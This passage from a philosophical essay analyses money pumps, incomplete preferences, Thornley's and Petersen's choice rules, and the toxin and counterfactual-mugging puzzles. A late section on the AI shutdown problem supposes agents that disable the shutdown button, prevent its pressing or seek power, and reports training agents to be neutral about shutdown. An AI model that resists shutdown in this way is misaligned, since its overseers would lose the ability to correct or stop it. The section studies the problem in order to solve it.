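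The comparison works less well for the Upfront Money Pump. The husband and wife disagree about C and B, whereas the agent has the same preferences at all three nodes. Gustafsson makes this point against Hedden, who defends exploitable agents by comparing their selves at different times to players in a prisoner's dilemma. Selves that want the same things, and know what the earlier ones did, shouldn't have trouble coordinating. If the agent at node 1 can't trust itself at node 3, the fault must lie in the preferences it has at both nodes. This is a good reason to doubt that the agent is just like a couple, but it doesn't show that the remedy is to be resolute, since the agent could also stop having cyclic preferences.

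### The self-torturer

Quinn (1990) presented a much longer cycle in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*. A man wears a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he can try out all the settings and then either stay where he is or move up by one and receive $10,000. He can never permanently move down. Because he can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, he always prefers to move up. But the highest settings are agonising, and he would rather have no money at 0 than $10 million at 1,000.

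A myopic man moves up every week until he reaches 1,000. Foresight can prevent this, but it may lead him to stop at a strange place. Suppose that he prefers the higher of two settings if they are fewer than 100 apart and otherwise the lower, and that refusing to move up ends the experiment. He would continue to 1,000 from any setting between 901 and 999. At 900 he would foresee this and stop. He would therefore continue to 900 from any setting between 801 and 899, stop at 800, and so on down to 0, where he would refuse to begin. Yet he prefers any setting from 1 to 99 over 0. If the device had 50 more settings at the top, the same reasoning would lead him to stop at 50 with $500,000, even though he would never use the added settings.

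According to White (2017), the most common solution is for the man to adopt a reasonable plan about when to stop and stick to it. Quinn favoured this solution too. Suppose the man plans to stop at 50. When he gets there, he prefers 51, as he did when he made the plan. Quinn assumes that the man doesn't lack willpower, so he could move to 51 and stop there, gaining another $10,000 and feeling no more pain than at 50. He is in much the same position as the agent at node 3, to whom the exploiter offers C for nothing.

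One difference is that the self-torturer's series continues. At 51 he will have the same reason to move to 52. If he takes moving up once as a sign that he will always move up, he should compare 50 with 1,000 and stay at 50. This reasoning resembles the smoker's belief that one cigarette decides whether she ever quits, and it has the same limitation, because if he can stop at 51, moving there doesn't commit him to anything worse.

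It is also hard to see why the self-torturer should care about 50 in particular. Gustafsson raises this problem for an agent that receives an endless series of improving offers and plans to stop after some enormous number of them. It chose the number arbitrarily, so on reaching it, the agent has no reason to stop there rather than later. The self-torturer can answer that he has to stop somewhere and that any exact setting would be arbitrary. That is a good reason to choose a stopping point, and choosing 50 gives it a status that 51 lacks. But someone who accepts separability will deny that this status matters once he reaches 50.

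### Which preferences survive

If the self-torturer refuses to move to 51 while still preferring it, he keeps all of his original preferences. But if making the plan causes him to prefer 50 to 51, he loses one of the preferences that created the puzzle. The five readings that help at node 3 also differ in whether the agent keeps its original preferences.

| Reading | What the agent prefers at node 3 | What happens to its original preferences |
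| --- | --- | --- |
| Counter-Preferential | C, though it refuses it | it keeps them |
| Constraint | C, though it can't take it | it keeps them, but has fewer options |
| Revision | A | it gives up its preference for C over A |
| Second-Order | C, but it wants not to act on this | it keeps them only if steadfastness isn't part of what it prefers overall |
| Fine-Grained | A with the plan kept | it ranks the cups as before, but not the full outcomes |

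The Counter-Preferential Approach is the only one on which the agent clearly keeps both its cyclic preferences and its freedom to take C. Defending cyclic preferences by appealing to resoluteness therefore requires defending choices that go against a strict preference, which means rejecting separability.

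## Incomplete preferences: an agent that remembers what it turned down

To keep its money in the Upfront Money Pump, an agent with cyclic preferences has to refuse an option it strictly prefers. An agent with incomplete preferences has an easier task, because it lacks a preference between some pairs of options and can choose between those based on its past decisions. To do this, it has to remember which options it turned down.

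### Telling a gap from indifference

Expected utility theory assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that an agent comparing any two options either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses an example from Jean-Paul Sartre to show how someone's preferences can be incomplete. A student has to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home to look after his elderly mother. He prefers neither option, but he doesn't consider them equally good either.

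The small-improvement test distinguishes such a preferential gap from indifference. Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B, but prefers A+, a slightly improved version of A, to A. If it is indifferent between A and B, it should prefer A+ to B. For example, someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an eleventh dollar. If the agent still has no preference between A+ and B, it has a preferential gap between A and B. Sartre's student would presumably be just as torn if he could do slightly more for the Free French. A woman choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may be just as torn if the egg comes with a dollar.

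No utility function can represent this woman's preferences. She prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone, so the egg with the dollar would need a higher utility. But she has no preference between the album and either of them, so the album would need the same utility as both.

Wang mentions a minority view that hard choices are hard only because the chooser doesn't know enough. If that is right, the gap in the woman's preferences would close once she learned more. Until then, she still has to choose and faces the same money pump.

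### A pump that doesn't compel

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this pump in 1997. Suppose the woman has the egg (A). At node 1, an exploiter offers to trade her the album (B) for it. If she accepts, he offers at node 2 to give back the egg in return for the album and a dollar, which would leave her with A−, the egg minus a dollar. She knows about both offers from the start. She prefers A to A−, but has no preference between A and B or between A− and B.

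Her preferences allow her to accept the first offer, and also the second. If she accepts both, she has paid a dollar for an egg she already had. If she tosses a coin at each node, this happens one time in four. If the exploiter kept repeating the two offers, she would lose about 25 cents per offer in the long run.

However, she could refuse either offer without acting against a preference. In the Upfront Money Pump, the agent's preferences determine its choice at every node. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, uses this difference to define two standards. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to take a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it never takes a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, whether or not its preferences compel it to. Even a myopic agent with gaps in its preferences can be unexploitable, at least when no chance events are involved.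 Chang's pump tests whether such an agent can also be opportunistic.

Foresight helps only if the woman can predict her choice at node 2. If she knows she would swap the album for A−, she can see that giving up the egg leads to A−, so she keeps the egg. But her preferences don't settle what she would do at node 2, so backward induction may not give her a prediction.

She could trade only for things she strictly prefers to what she has. This rule would protect her from Chang's pump. But if the second offer were the egg plus a dollar (A+), she would miss out on the dollar, because she would refuse the album at node 1 and keep the egg (A) instead of making the two trades that lead to A+.

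### Thornley's policy

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a different policy: if the agent has turned down an option, it never chooses anything it strictly disprefers to that option. An agent could carry out this policy with a stored set of rejected options, which starts empty. At each node, the agent would:

1. List the outcomes it can still reach.
2. Strike out any outcome that is strictly worse than something in the stored set.
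3. Strike out any outcome that is strictly worse than another on the list.
4. Move towards any outcome that is left, picking arbitrarily if there are several.
5. Add to the stored set every outcome that this move has put out of reach.

At node 1 of Chang's pump, the woman strikes out A− because A is better, and picks arbitrarily between A and B. If she picks B, she trades the egg for the album and adds A to the stored set. At node 2 she can reach B and A−, but she strikes out A− because it is worse than the stored A, and keeps the album. If the second offer is instead the egg plus a dollar, she strikes out A at node 1 because she can reach A+, so she accepts the album and ends up with either B or A+.

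The agent doesn't have to remember much. At node 2 the woman only needs to remember that she turned down the egg. She can forget any plan she made and her reasons for it. If her preferences are transitive, she can also delete A− from the stored set once it contains A, since anything worse than A− is also worse than A.

Memory matters more here than in any earlier case. Remembering the egg she turned down is enough to guide the woman at node 2, because she has no contrary preference to overcome, whereas the potential addict still wants the next dose even when he remembers his plan. If she forgets the egg, she has nothing to guide her choice between the album and the egg minus a dollar.

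### Why the policy never conflicts with a preference

Thornley argues that this policy makes an agent immune to every money pump for completeness without ever requiring it to act against a preference. His proof assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance what trades it will face, and can use backward induction.

Suppose the agent turns down A and reaches a node where it can have B or C. The policy can conflict with the agent's preference only by forbidding the option the agent prefers. Say the agent prefers B to C, but the policy forbids B because B is worse than A. By transitivity, C is also worse than A, so both options are worse than A. But the agent knew what the node contained and could predict what it would choose there, so it would not have given up A to reach it, and the conflict can't arise.

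The same reasoning works with any number of options. If the policy permits X, it also permits anything the agent prefers to X. Suppose the agent prefers Y to X, but the policy forbids Y because Y is worse than a rejected option Z. Then X is also worse than Z, so the policy would forbid X too. So if the policy permits any options at a node, the agent can choose one of them without passing up anything there that it prefers. This part of the argument needs only transitivity. The other two assumptions are there to guarantee that the policy permits something.

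### When everything left is worse

Without that guarantee, the policy can forbid every available option. Suppose the woman trades the egg for the album, and then an unforeseen fire destroys the album. An insurer offers her $100 or $50. She prefers the egg to either amount and to nothing, so the policy forbids her to take either amount or to refuse both.

This isn't a counterexample to Thornley's proof, because the woman didn't know what would happen. But an agent acting in the world needs an instruction for such cases. It could empty the stored set whenever step 2 strikes out everything, then continue with step 3. The woman would take the $100 and start a new set. Emptying the old set doesn't make her worse off, because she can no longer get anything as good as the egg.

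This repair doesn't help when the loss leaves her an option that the policy permits. Suppose the insurer offers either a scratched egg or a box of old letters, and she has no preference between the letters and an egg in any condition. The policy requires her to take the letters, since the scratched egg is worse than the one she gave up. Taking them doesn't go against her preferences, but the restriction no longer protects her from anything, because a fire caused her loss and refusing the scratched egg can't undo it.

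The policy can leave the agent with no permitted option even when she foresees the risk. Suppose the woman can trade the egg for a coin toss. On heads she gets the egg and $1,000, and on tails she gets the egg but must pay either $1 or $2, as she chooses. She might well prefer this gamble to the egg. But if the coin lands tails, both remaining outcomes are worse than the egg she gave up, so the policy forbids both. To avoid this, the agent has to compare whole plans, including what to do after bad luck, rather than final outcomes.

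### Petersen's rule

Petersen's rule does compare plans. It starts from Strong Maximality, a rule for single choices from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under Strong Maximality, the agent first strikes out every option that is strictly worse than another. It then strikes out any remaining option it considers exactly as good as one already struck out, and repeats this step until it can strike out no more.

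Suppose an agent prefers A to B, is indifferent between B and C, and has no preference between A and C. If it ruled out only B, it could still choose C, even though it is indifferent between the two. Strong Maximality also rules out C, leaving only A. If the agent's preferences were transitive, it would already prefer A to C, and this extra step would make no difference. Bradley requires only Suzumura consistency, which is weaker than transitivity. It forbids a chain of options, each at least as good as the next, that returns to its starting point and contains a strict preference.

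Petersen's rule for sequences of choices is called Dynamic Strong Maximality. A plan is permissible at a node if and only if:

- (a) it is strongly maximal among the plans still available at that node, and
- (b) no other plan that meets condition (a) was more choiceworthy earlier.

In Chang's pump, the woman starts with three plans: keep the egg, trade once and keep the album, or trade twice and end up with A−. She prefers keeping the egg to trading twice, so only keeping the egg and trading once are acceptable at the start. At node 2, keeping the album and trading again both meet condition (a), because she has no preference between B and A−. But of these two, only keeping the album was part of an acceptable plan at the start, so condition (b) rules out the second trade.

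After the coin lands tails, the rule lets her pay the $1. Condition (a) rules out paying $2, and condition (b) compares the remaining plan only with other plans still available. So having given up the egg can't leave her without a permissible choice.

Petersen proves that an agent that follows this rule is dynamically consistent, assuming its preferences among plans don't change as it moves through the tree. It never later accepts a plan it would have rejected at the start, so it never ends up following a plan strictly worse than another it could have followed.

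| How the agent chooses | Where the result holds |
| --- | --- |
| Naive, choosing a plan afresh at every node | trees without chance, and trees with chance if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it |
| Sophisticated, applying the rule in backward induction | trees with or without chance, even if probabilities depend on later plans |
| Resolute | all of these, since the agent never carries out a plan that was worse than another at the start |

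The naive agent's inclusion here is surprising, since it kept abandoning its plans in the earlier cases. But an agent with preference gaps can safely be naive if it uses this rule, because condition (b) makes it take account of its earlier judgement each time it plans. Petersen shows that being sophisticated is not enough without condition (b), because an agent that combines backward induction with ordinary Strong Maximality may still fail to be opportunistic.

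The agent has to remember more than one that follows Thornley's policy. It must remember which plans it found acceptable earlier, or enough of the tree to work them out again. Petersen lists a paper on the same subject, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

### Does a rejected option give a reason?

At node 2 both rules allow the woman to take only B, though she could take either B or A− if she faced them as a new problem. The rules therefore violate separability, a principle Gustafsson accepts. Following Broome, he holds that turning down A gives her no reason to choose B over A−. The free egg is gone, and the two remaining options are as good as they would be if she had never had it.

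Thornley can agree that she has no such reason. Her preferences don't settle the choice at node 2, so her memory of the egg can settle it, just as a coin flip could. This is the Conservative Approach to resoluteness, and it works here because the woman, unlike the agent with cyclic preferences, has no preference against keeping the album.

This answer shows that an agent needn't lose anything by having incomplete preferences. It doesn't fully answer Gustafsson, who wants to know which preferences are rational. If taking A− at node 2 is still permissible, a rational woman may pay a dollar for nothing. If she were instead indifferent between the egg and the album, she would prefer the album to A−, and her preferences would rule out the second trade. The disagreement is about whether rational preferences must rule out a sure loss or need only allow the agent to avoid one.

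Broome discusses a case with the same structure in his paper on whether intentions are reasons. God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac, and the values of obeying God and saving Isaac are assumed to be incommensurable. Abraham can stay at home or set out for the mountain. If he sets out and then turns back, Isaac lives but no longer trusts his father, which is worse than if they had stayed at home. On Broome's view, Abraham's intention to obey gives him no reason to go on. It is therefore permissible for him to set out and then permissible to turn back, even though he ends up with a worse outcome than he could have had.

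Thornley's policy would prevent this by forbidding Abraham to turn back, so he would have to sacrifice Isaac. That is hard to accept, and it suggests that a tie-breaker can matter a great deal when the options are so different. But the policy forbids him to turn back only while he has no preference between that and going on. Suppose that at the mountain he comes to prefer turning back. He still thinks staying at home would have been better, so both remaining options are now worse than one he rejected. If he empties the stored set in such cases, he can turn back.

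### Completing the preferences in advance

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences can do better by filling them before it starts to choose. In their example, two friends share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new topping. One ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy. The other ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. They therefore refuse to swap mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni, and so miss chances to get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

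The friends could sign a contract to accept some of these swaps. Suppose that over 100 evenings they would be offered anchovy in place of mushroom on 20, and pepperoni in place of anchovy on 40 others. If they accept every anchovy offer and a random half of the pepperoni offers, they eat anchovy as often as before. But they eat mushroom on 20 fewer evenings and pepperoni on 20 more, which both prefer.

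Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with such gaps has an incentive to complete its preferences, and that only a utility maximiser has no such incentive. They describe the argument as intuitive and not fully rigorous. They also point out that the friends, oddly, look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

Thornley replies that the friends' trading rule causes the loss. An agent using the stored set would accept the anchovy without any contract if it knew that an offer of pepperoni would follow, because it prefers pepperoni to mushroom. Wentworth answers that the friends in his example don't know which offers will come. Thornley then treats accepting the anchovy as a gamble with, for example, a 50% chance of a later offer of pepperoni. He says the friends should accept if they prefer this gamble to mushroom, but that keeping the mushroom isn't a mistake if they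 have no preference between the two.

It may seem that they have to prefer the gamble, since it leads either to pepperoni, which is better than mushroom, or to anchovy, which isn't worse. But suppose they always preferred one lottery to another when it did better in some events and never did worse. Consider three lotteries:

| Lottery | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | pepperoni | mushroom | anchovy |
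| Y | mushroom | anchovy | pepperoni |
| Z | anchovy | pepperoni | mushroom |

X does better than Y in event 1, and the friends have no preference between the results in the other two events. In the same way, Y does better than Z in event 3, and Z does better than X in event 2. Under this principle, the friends would therefore prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which could expose them to a money pump for cyclic preferences. So Thornley is right that they can reject the principle.

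Wentworth and Lorell's argument is stronger when applied to a designer who can look ahead but has to build an agent that can't. The designer may well complete the agent's preferences, and a training process might have the same effect. Thornley accepts this, but adds that human designers can leave the preferences incomplete if they want to.

### Do past choices harden into preferences?

Each option in the stored set restricts what the agent may choose later. If these restrictions kept accumulating, an agent with gaps in its preferences might end up behaving as though they were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling, and argues that it doesn't happen when the agent knows its decision tree. Imagine a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water and picks one arbitrarily. Once it starts walking, we can predict where it will end up because it is completing a plan, but it doesn't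 prefer that option and was free to choose the other.

However, options that the agent didn't foresee can also have this effect. Suppose the woman thinks her only choice is between the egg and the album, and she takes the album. The exploiter then surprises her by offering the egg back for the album and a dollar. Petersen extends the rule to such cases by having her compare her options with everything she knew she could have had. She will therefore always refuse the trade, although she has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar (A−).

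Petersen proves that this has a limit. Suppose we can sort outcomes into classes so that the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but no two from different classes. However many surprises the agent meets, its choice stays arbitrary among at least as many outcomes as there are classes, including the best outcome in each class.

Ordinary gaps don't satisfy this assumption. The woman presumably prefers the egg plus $10 million to the album. She can also compare the egg plus $10 million with the egg alone, but she can't compare the egg alone with the album. We therefore can't sort these three outcomes into classes. The proof applies only to an agent whose gaps no improvement would close.

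Wentworth also objects that safety depends much more on how an agent behaves while carrying out its plan than on whether it was free to choose another plan at the start. Petersen replies that a gap still affects what the agent would do in other problems. If it takes B from a set containing A, A+ and B, we might explain this as indifference between A+ and B. But an indifferent agent would then have to take B+ from a set containing A+, B and B+, whereas an agent with a gap might take A+. This is a good answer to the claim that the agent has complete preferences. It is less reassuring to someone watching a single agent follow a single plan, because some complete ranking will fit any one series of choices.

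An agent may also have no reason to keep its gaps. Usually, an agent that prefers A to B has a reason to resist anything that would reverse this preference, since the agent would then choose B. But if it has a gap between A and B, coming to prefer B would only make it choose something it was already willing to choose. Thornley calls this a serious limitation. He suggests training agents to value their current pattern of preferences, but says he wouldn't want to rely on it.

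### Must advanced agents maximise expected utility?

These disputes bear on a common argument about AI, the coherence argument. Its first premise is that an agent risks following a dominated strategy unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. The second is that sufficiently advanced agents won't follow dominated strategies. The conclusion is that we will be able to represent such agents as expected utility maximisers. People often add that these agents will seek power and resist shutdown.

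Thornley objects that people often present the first premise as a theorem, although the theorems they cite don't establish it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and independent in the sense Allais's choices violate. Their theorem isn't about losses. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

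The argument from sure losses to the axioms needs money pumps, which depend on assumptions about how agents choose. Gustafsson has the most thorough set of pumps, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, and he calls the one for continuity only "almost a money-pump argument". So if Chang's pump fails to establish completeness, these arguments can't establish it either.

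Chang's pump fails against an agent that looks ahead and remembers what it turned down, so the coherence argument gives little reason to expect such an agent to complete its preferences. The argument has more force against an agent that forgets, because that agent could lose money in Chang's pump if its preferences had gaps, but not if they were complete. *Bracketing Cluelessness* takes a similar approach in ethics. It defends theories on which some acts are neither better than, worse than, nor equal to others. To answer the charge that such theories give up value and gain nothing in return, it extends one of them to sequences of choices.

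None of this shows that artificial agents will have gaps. Wang argues that those designed as optimisers can't recognise one. Many of them combine their objectives into a single score using fixed weights, which makes their preferences complete by construction. Others list the options that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. That list doesn't reveal a gap, because two options on it might be equally good, or one might be far better than the other. If Wang is right, an agent's preferences may be complete because of how engineers built it, whether or not incompleteness would have left it worse off.

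### Agents that don't mind when they are shut down

Thornley is interested in gaps because of the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley's theorem shows why this is difficult for an agent that satisfies six assumptions, which Thorstad (2026) sets out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Such an agent will try to prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects when nobody presses the button, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects when somebody does.

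An agent that leaves the button alone therefore has to lack a preference between short and long runs, but it can't be indifferent between them. Suppose its task is to collect coins, and it is indifferent between a short run with 3 coins and any longer run. By transitivity, it is then indifferent between a long run with 5 coins and a long run with 50, so it has no reason to collect more coins. Thornley solves this by giving the agent preferences only between runs of the same length, and preferential gaps between runs of different lengths.

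One of the six assumptions is backward induction. A resolute agent decides its later choices in advance instead of predicting them, so the theorem doesn't cover it, even if its preferences are complete. But being resolute doesn't make an agent willing to shut down. If it prefers at the start to keep running, its best plan may be to disable the shutdown button, and it will carry out that plan.

Thorstad questions the assumption that an agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the shutdown button, but doesn't dispute backward induction. An agent that respects human wishes might prefer to comply once someone has asked it to shut down. If so, it wouldn't need gaps in its preferences to be safe. Thornley's case for gaps is therefore strongest if we can't count on agents to care about such requests.

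Researchers have begun to train agents along these lines. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds to be neutral about how long a run lasts. They measured neutrality as −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l), where Pr(l) is the probability that the agent brings about a run of length l. With two possible lengths, the maximum is 1, reached when each has a probability of 50%. The trained agents came close to the maximum while collecting nearly as many coins as they could in runs of each length.

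Thorstad objects that this neutrality makes an agent forgo rewards. In one example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both available coins, while a neutral agent presses it only half the time. If the longer run contained a thousand coins, the neutral agent would still give them up half the time.

These agents have the wide gaps that Petersen's proof requires, since each length forms its own class. But remembering rejected options could interfere with their neutrality. Suppose an agent turns down a long run with 10 coins for a short run with 4, and is then unexpectedly offered a long run with 8. It has no preference between the 8-coin long run and the short run, so without its memory it could choose either. If it remembers the 10-coin run, it has to refuse the 8-coin one and will always choose to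 shut down early. Thornley's proposal includes further requirements on how agents choose between lotteries, which might prevent this. In 2023 Petersen had not worked out how an agent would behave if it followed both those requirements and Dynamic Strong Maximality.

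## The toxin, the hitchhiker and the coin toss: plans that pay only if they would be carried out

An agent with gaps in its preferences can follow a plan without acting against any preference it has. In the next three problems, the agent clearly prefers to abandon its plan when the time comes, and it could have predicted this from the start. It benefits from being the kind of agent that would carry out the plan, but by the time it has to act, it has already received or missed that benefit, and carrying out the plan would only make it worse off.

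### An intention worth a million dollars

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagines a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner reliably detects whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, and you can keep it whether or not you drink.

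You would happily be ill for a day for a million dollars. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. If you can see at midnight that you won't drink, you don't intend to, and you get nothing. Planning to form the intention now and change your mind in the morning doesn't help, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink either.

You could solve the problem by precommitting. For example, you could sign a contract to give everything you own to your least favourite political party if you don't drink, or hire a hitman to kill you if you don't. But the billionaire's terms rule out such incentives, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. You have to form the intention just by deciding to drink, which Kavka thinks is impossible or extremely difficult. He thinks intentions are dispositions to act that are based on reasons for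 acting. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink, much as a bribe gives you a reason to believe something but no evidence that it is true. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, philosophers widely, though not universally, agree that ordinary rational agents couldn't form this intention just by making a decision.

A sophisticated chooser predicts that it won't drink, so it gets nothing. A resolute chooser gets the million but is ill for a day. A naive chooser could do better than both. It adopts the plan to drink without asking whether it will follow through, so the scanner detects a real intention. In the afternoon it leaves the toxin alone and keeps the money. This works only because the naive chooser is wrong about what it will do, so nobody who understood how they choose could use the trick on purpose. The trick would also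 fail if the scanner predicted actions instead of detecting intentions.

### The hitchhiker and the harvest

Derek Parfit's hitchhiker faces someone who makes that kind of prediction. A man's car breaks down in the desert at night. The only other driver around will take him home for a reward of, say, $100, which he can't pay until they arrive. The man can't lie convincingly, so the driver can tell whether he will pay. Once he is home, paying gains him nothing. If he cares only about his own interests and will act on them, he won't pay, so the driver leaves him in the desert.

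*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) adapts a story with the same structure from David Hume. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week after that. Both would do better if they harvested together. But the first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he would gain nothing by returning his neighbour's help. The neighbour knows this and doesn't help, so they both harvest alone.

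Gauthier rejects the defence that the first farmer, being unable to give a sincere assurance, has done as well as a rational person can. He argues that being rational doesn't limit what a person can do in the way that a lack of strength or skill does. A rational person chooses among possible acts on the basis of reasons. If those reasons come from the aim of having one's life go as well as possible, it would be strange if acting on them successfully made one's life go worse than it could have.

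Gauthier also considers a reply he associates with Parfit, that it may be rational to make oneself irrational. On this reply, the farmer should convince himself, falsely, that he will have good reason to return the help, because believing this would get his crops in. Gauthier thinks this relies on a bad analogy between action and belief. Truth is a standard for beliefs that doesn't depend on how we arrive at them, so a useful belief can still be false. He denies that individual actions have a similar standard. On his view, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go best, counting the opportunities it opens up as well as the actions it leads to. An action is rational if a rational way of deliberating would select it. The farmer gets help only if he deliberates in a way that would lead him to return it, so returning it is rational.

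### Gauthier's test

Gauthier doesn't think people should keep every commitment. A man who promises to meet someone tomorrow "come what may", forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview, should break his promise if breaking it would do little harm.

He should keep even some commitments that it was irrational to make. Suppose he mistakenly offers $100 for something when he should have known that the seller would take $50. If he would go back on any offer that later looked too generous, nobody who knew this would sell to him.

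Gauthier therefore has the agent ask, when it is time to act, whether its life will go at least as well if it carries out the plan as it would have if it had never made a commitment of that kind. If so, it should carry out the plan. If not, the plan was foolish and the agent should do whatever is now best. So the man misses the meeting but pays the $100, provided the object is worth at least that much to him.

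The plan to drink the toxin passes easily, since having a million dollars and a day's illness is better than having neither. Gauthier concludes that you can intend to drink it and should then do so. He points out that you would agree to spend the night tied to a couch, with a timer set to release the toxin through a tube in your mouth, if the billionaire would accept this as proof of your intention. Simply deciding to drink it would be much more comfortable. Someone who agrees with Kavka can accept this and still think it crazy to drink. Gauthier thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". The hitchhiker's plan passes too, because being home without the $100 is better than being stuck in the desert.

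In the money pump, Gauthier compared keeping A with paying the fee, and Gustafsson replied that the comparison no longer applied by node 3. The same reply could be made here. By the afternoon, you have already formed the intention and can't change that. Your options are a million dollars with a day's illness and a million dollars without one, and an agent that accepts separability will consider only those options.

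Other critics focus on the link between the intention and the act. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises both Gauthier's and McClennen's accounts of how rationally forming an intention relates to rationally acting on it. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, argues that even if intending to drink is rational, drinking may not be. Gauthier has a good case that the disposition to drink is worth having. But he concludes that drinking is rational by defining a rational action as one that a rational way of deliberating selects, and someone who shares Kavka's view has no reason to accept that definition.

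### Why Bratman disagrees

Bratman thinks it can be rational to stick to a plan when tempted, but he and Gauthier disagree about the toxin. His no-regret condition supports following through on the plan only in the temptation case. An agent that resists temptation and waits for the larger reward is glad afterwards. If you drink the toxin, you will spend the night wishing you hadn't, since the money was already yours, whereas you won't regret leaving it alone. Foreseen regret therefore doesn't count against your preference for leaving the toxin alone, and if anything supports it.

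Bratman's view of what plans are for also counts against drinking. *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998) begins with the role of planning in organising our activities over time and coordinating them with other people's. The intention to drink does neither, because the billionaire pays for your state of mind at midnight and nobody is relying on you to drink.

This is harder to say about the hitchhiker, since the driver does rely on him to pay. But if the hitchhiker cares only about his own interests, he will be glad to have kept the $100, so the no-regret condition gives him no reason to hand it over. If the driver can see that the hitchhiker will reason this way, he will leave him in the desert. The condition therefore leads to the sort of loss Gauthier wants to avoid. This is a serious objection only if a theory of rational action should give an agent every benefit a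 disposition could bring, and Gauthier's treatment of threats suggests that his own theory doesn't.

### Failed threats and unlucky promises

Suppose two farms share a lane. The farmer at the far end has always helped maintain it but now plans to stop, because the nearer farmer needs the lane and would maintain it alone. The nearer farmer threatens to let it fall into disrepair. If the threat works, he does well. If it fails and he carries it out, he has no usable lane, which is worse for him than maintaining it alone, as he would have done without the threat. The threat fails Gauthier's test, and since the nearer farmer can see this in advance, he can't sincerely make it.

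When farmers agree to help each other harvest, the one who is helped first has to keep his promise only if it has worked, and by then he has already gained from it. This is unlike a threat, which has to be carried out only if it has failed.

Gauthier once held that if it was rational to adopt a plan, it is rational to carry it out in the circumstances the agent foresaw, and he used this view to defend deterrence. He gave it up because an agent makes a threat believing that this is its best course of action, and learns that it was wrong when the threat fails. If it carries out the threat anyway, it ignores what it has learned.

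However, the newer test can stop people from making good deals. In Gauthier's example, the first farmer gets 5 if he harvests alone. If he and his neighbour help each other, he has an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting 0, and he will know which before he has to return the help. The deal is worth 6.4 to him in advance. But in the unlucky case, returning the help would leave him worse off than if he had made no deal, so by the test he should not return it. The neighbour gets 10 if the first farmer returns the help, 0 if he doesn't, and 9 if they make no deal. With an 80% chance of getting the help back, the deal is worth only 8 to the neighbour, so he turns it down. Both farmers would have been better off in expectation if the first could have promised to return the help in either case.

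To deal with such cases, Gauthier extends the test to policies. A firm that retaliates against price cuts may lose money by retaliating on one occasion but still be better off than if it had never had the policy, in which case it should retaliate. Similarly, an agent can rationally carry out a particular threat or promise at a loss if the general policy has brought enough benefits, or can be expected to. Gauthier excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would harm the agent more, if carried out, than the whole policy could benefit it. A rational agent can't sincerely make such a threat, even one that is almost certain to work.

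This exclusion fits badly with Gauthier's standard for deliberation. If a way of deliberating is rational because of the opportunities it creates, then an agent that would carry out an apocalyptic threat could have the best prospects, as long as the threat was likely enough to work. Gauthier doesn't accept this conclusion because he also wants an agent's reasons to fit what it knows when it acts. He admits that no account of reasons can guarantee that an agent does best from the standpoint of every moment. When these standpoints conflict, an agent following updateless decision theory always takes the earlier one.

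### A coin toss that has already happened

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a problem in which the agent doesn't even have an earlier plan to keep. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails. You will never meet Omega again, and nothing else depends on what you do.

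Before the toss, being someone who would pay after tails has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and being someone who would refuse is worth nothing. After tails, paying just costs you $100. If you had known about the deal in advance, you could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 if you refused, but you hear about it only after the coin has landed.

By Gauthier's test you should refuse, even if you had planned to pay. Carrying out the plan would leave you $100 worse off than if you had made no plan, just as returning the help would hurt the unlucky farmer. A policy of paying could justify paying now if you expected many such offers, but you will get only this one.

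A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* gives a more ordinary case. While you are out, a friend buys you one of the last two tickets in a $10,000 draw for $100, and the ticket loses. Many people would pay the friend back. But they may do so for the sake of the friendship, and the friend might have given the winnings even to someone who would never have repaid a loss.

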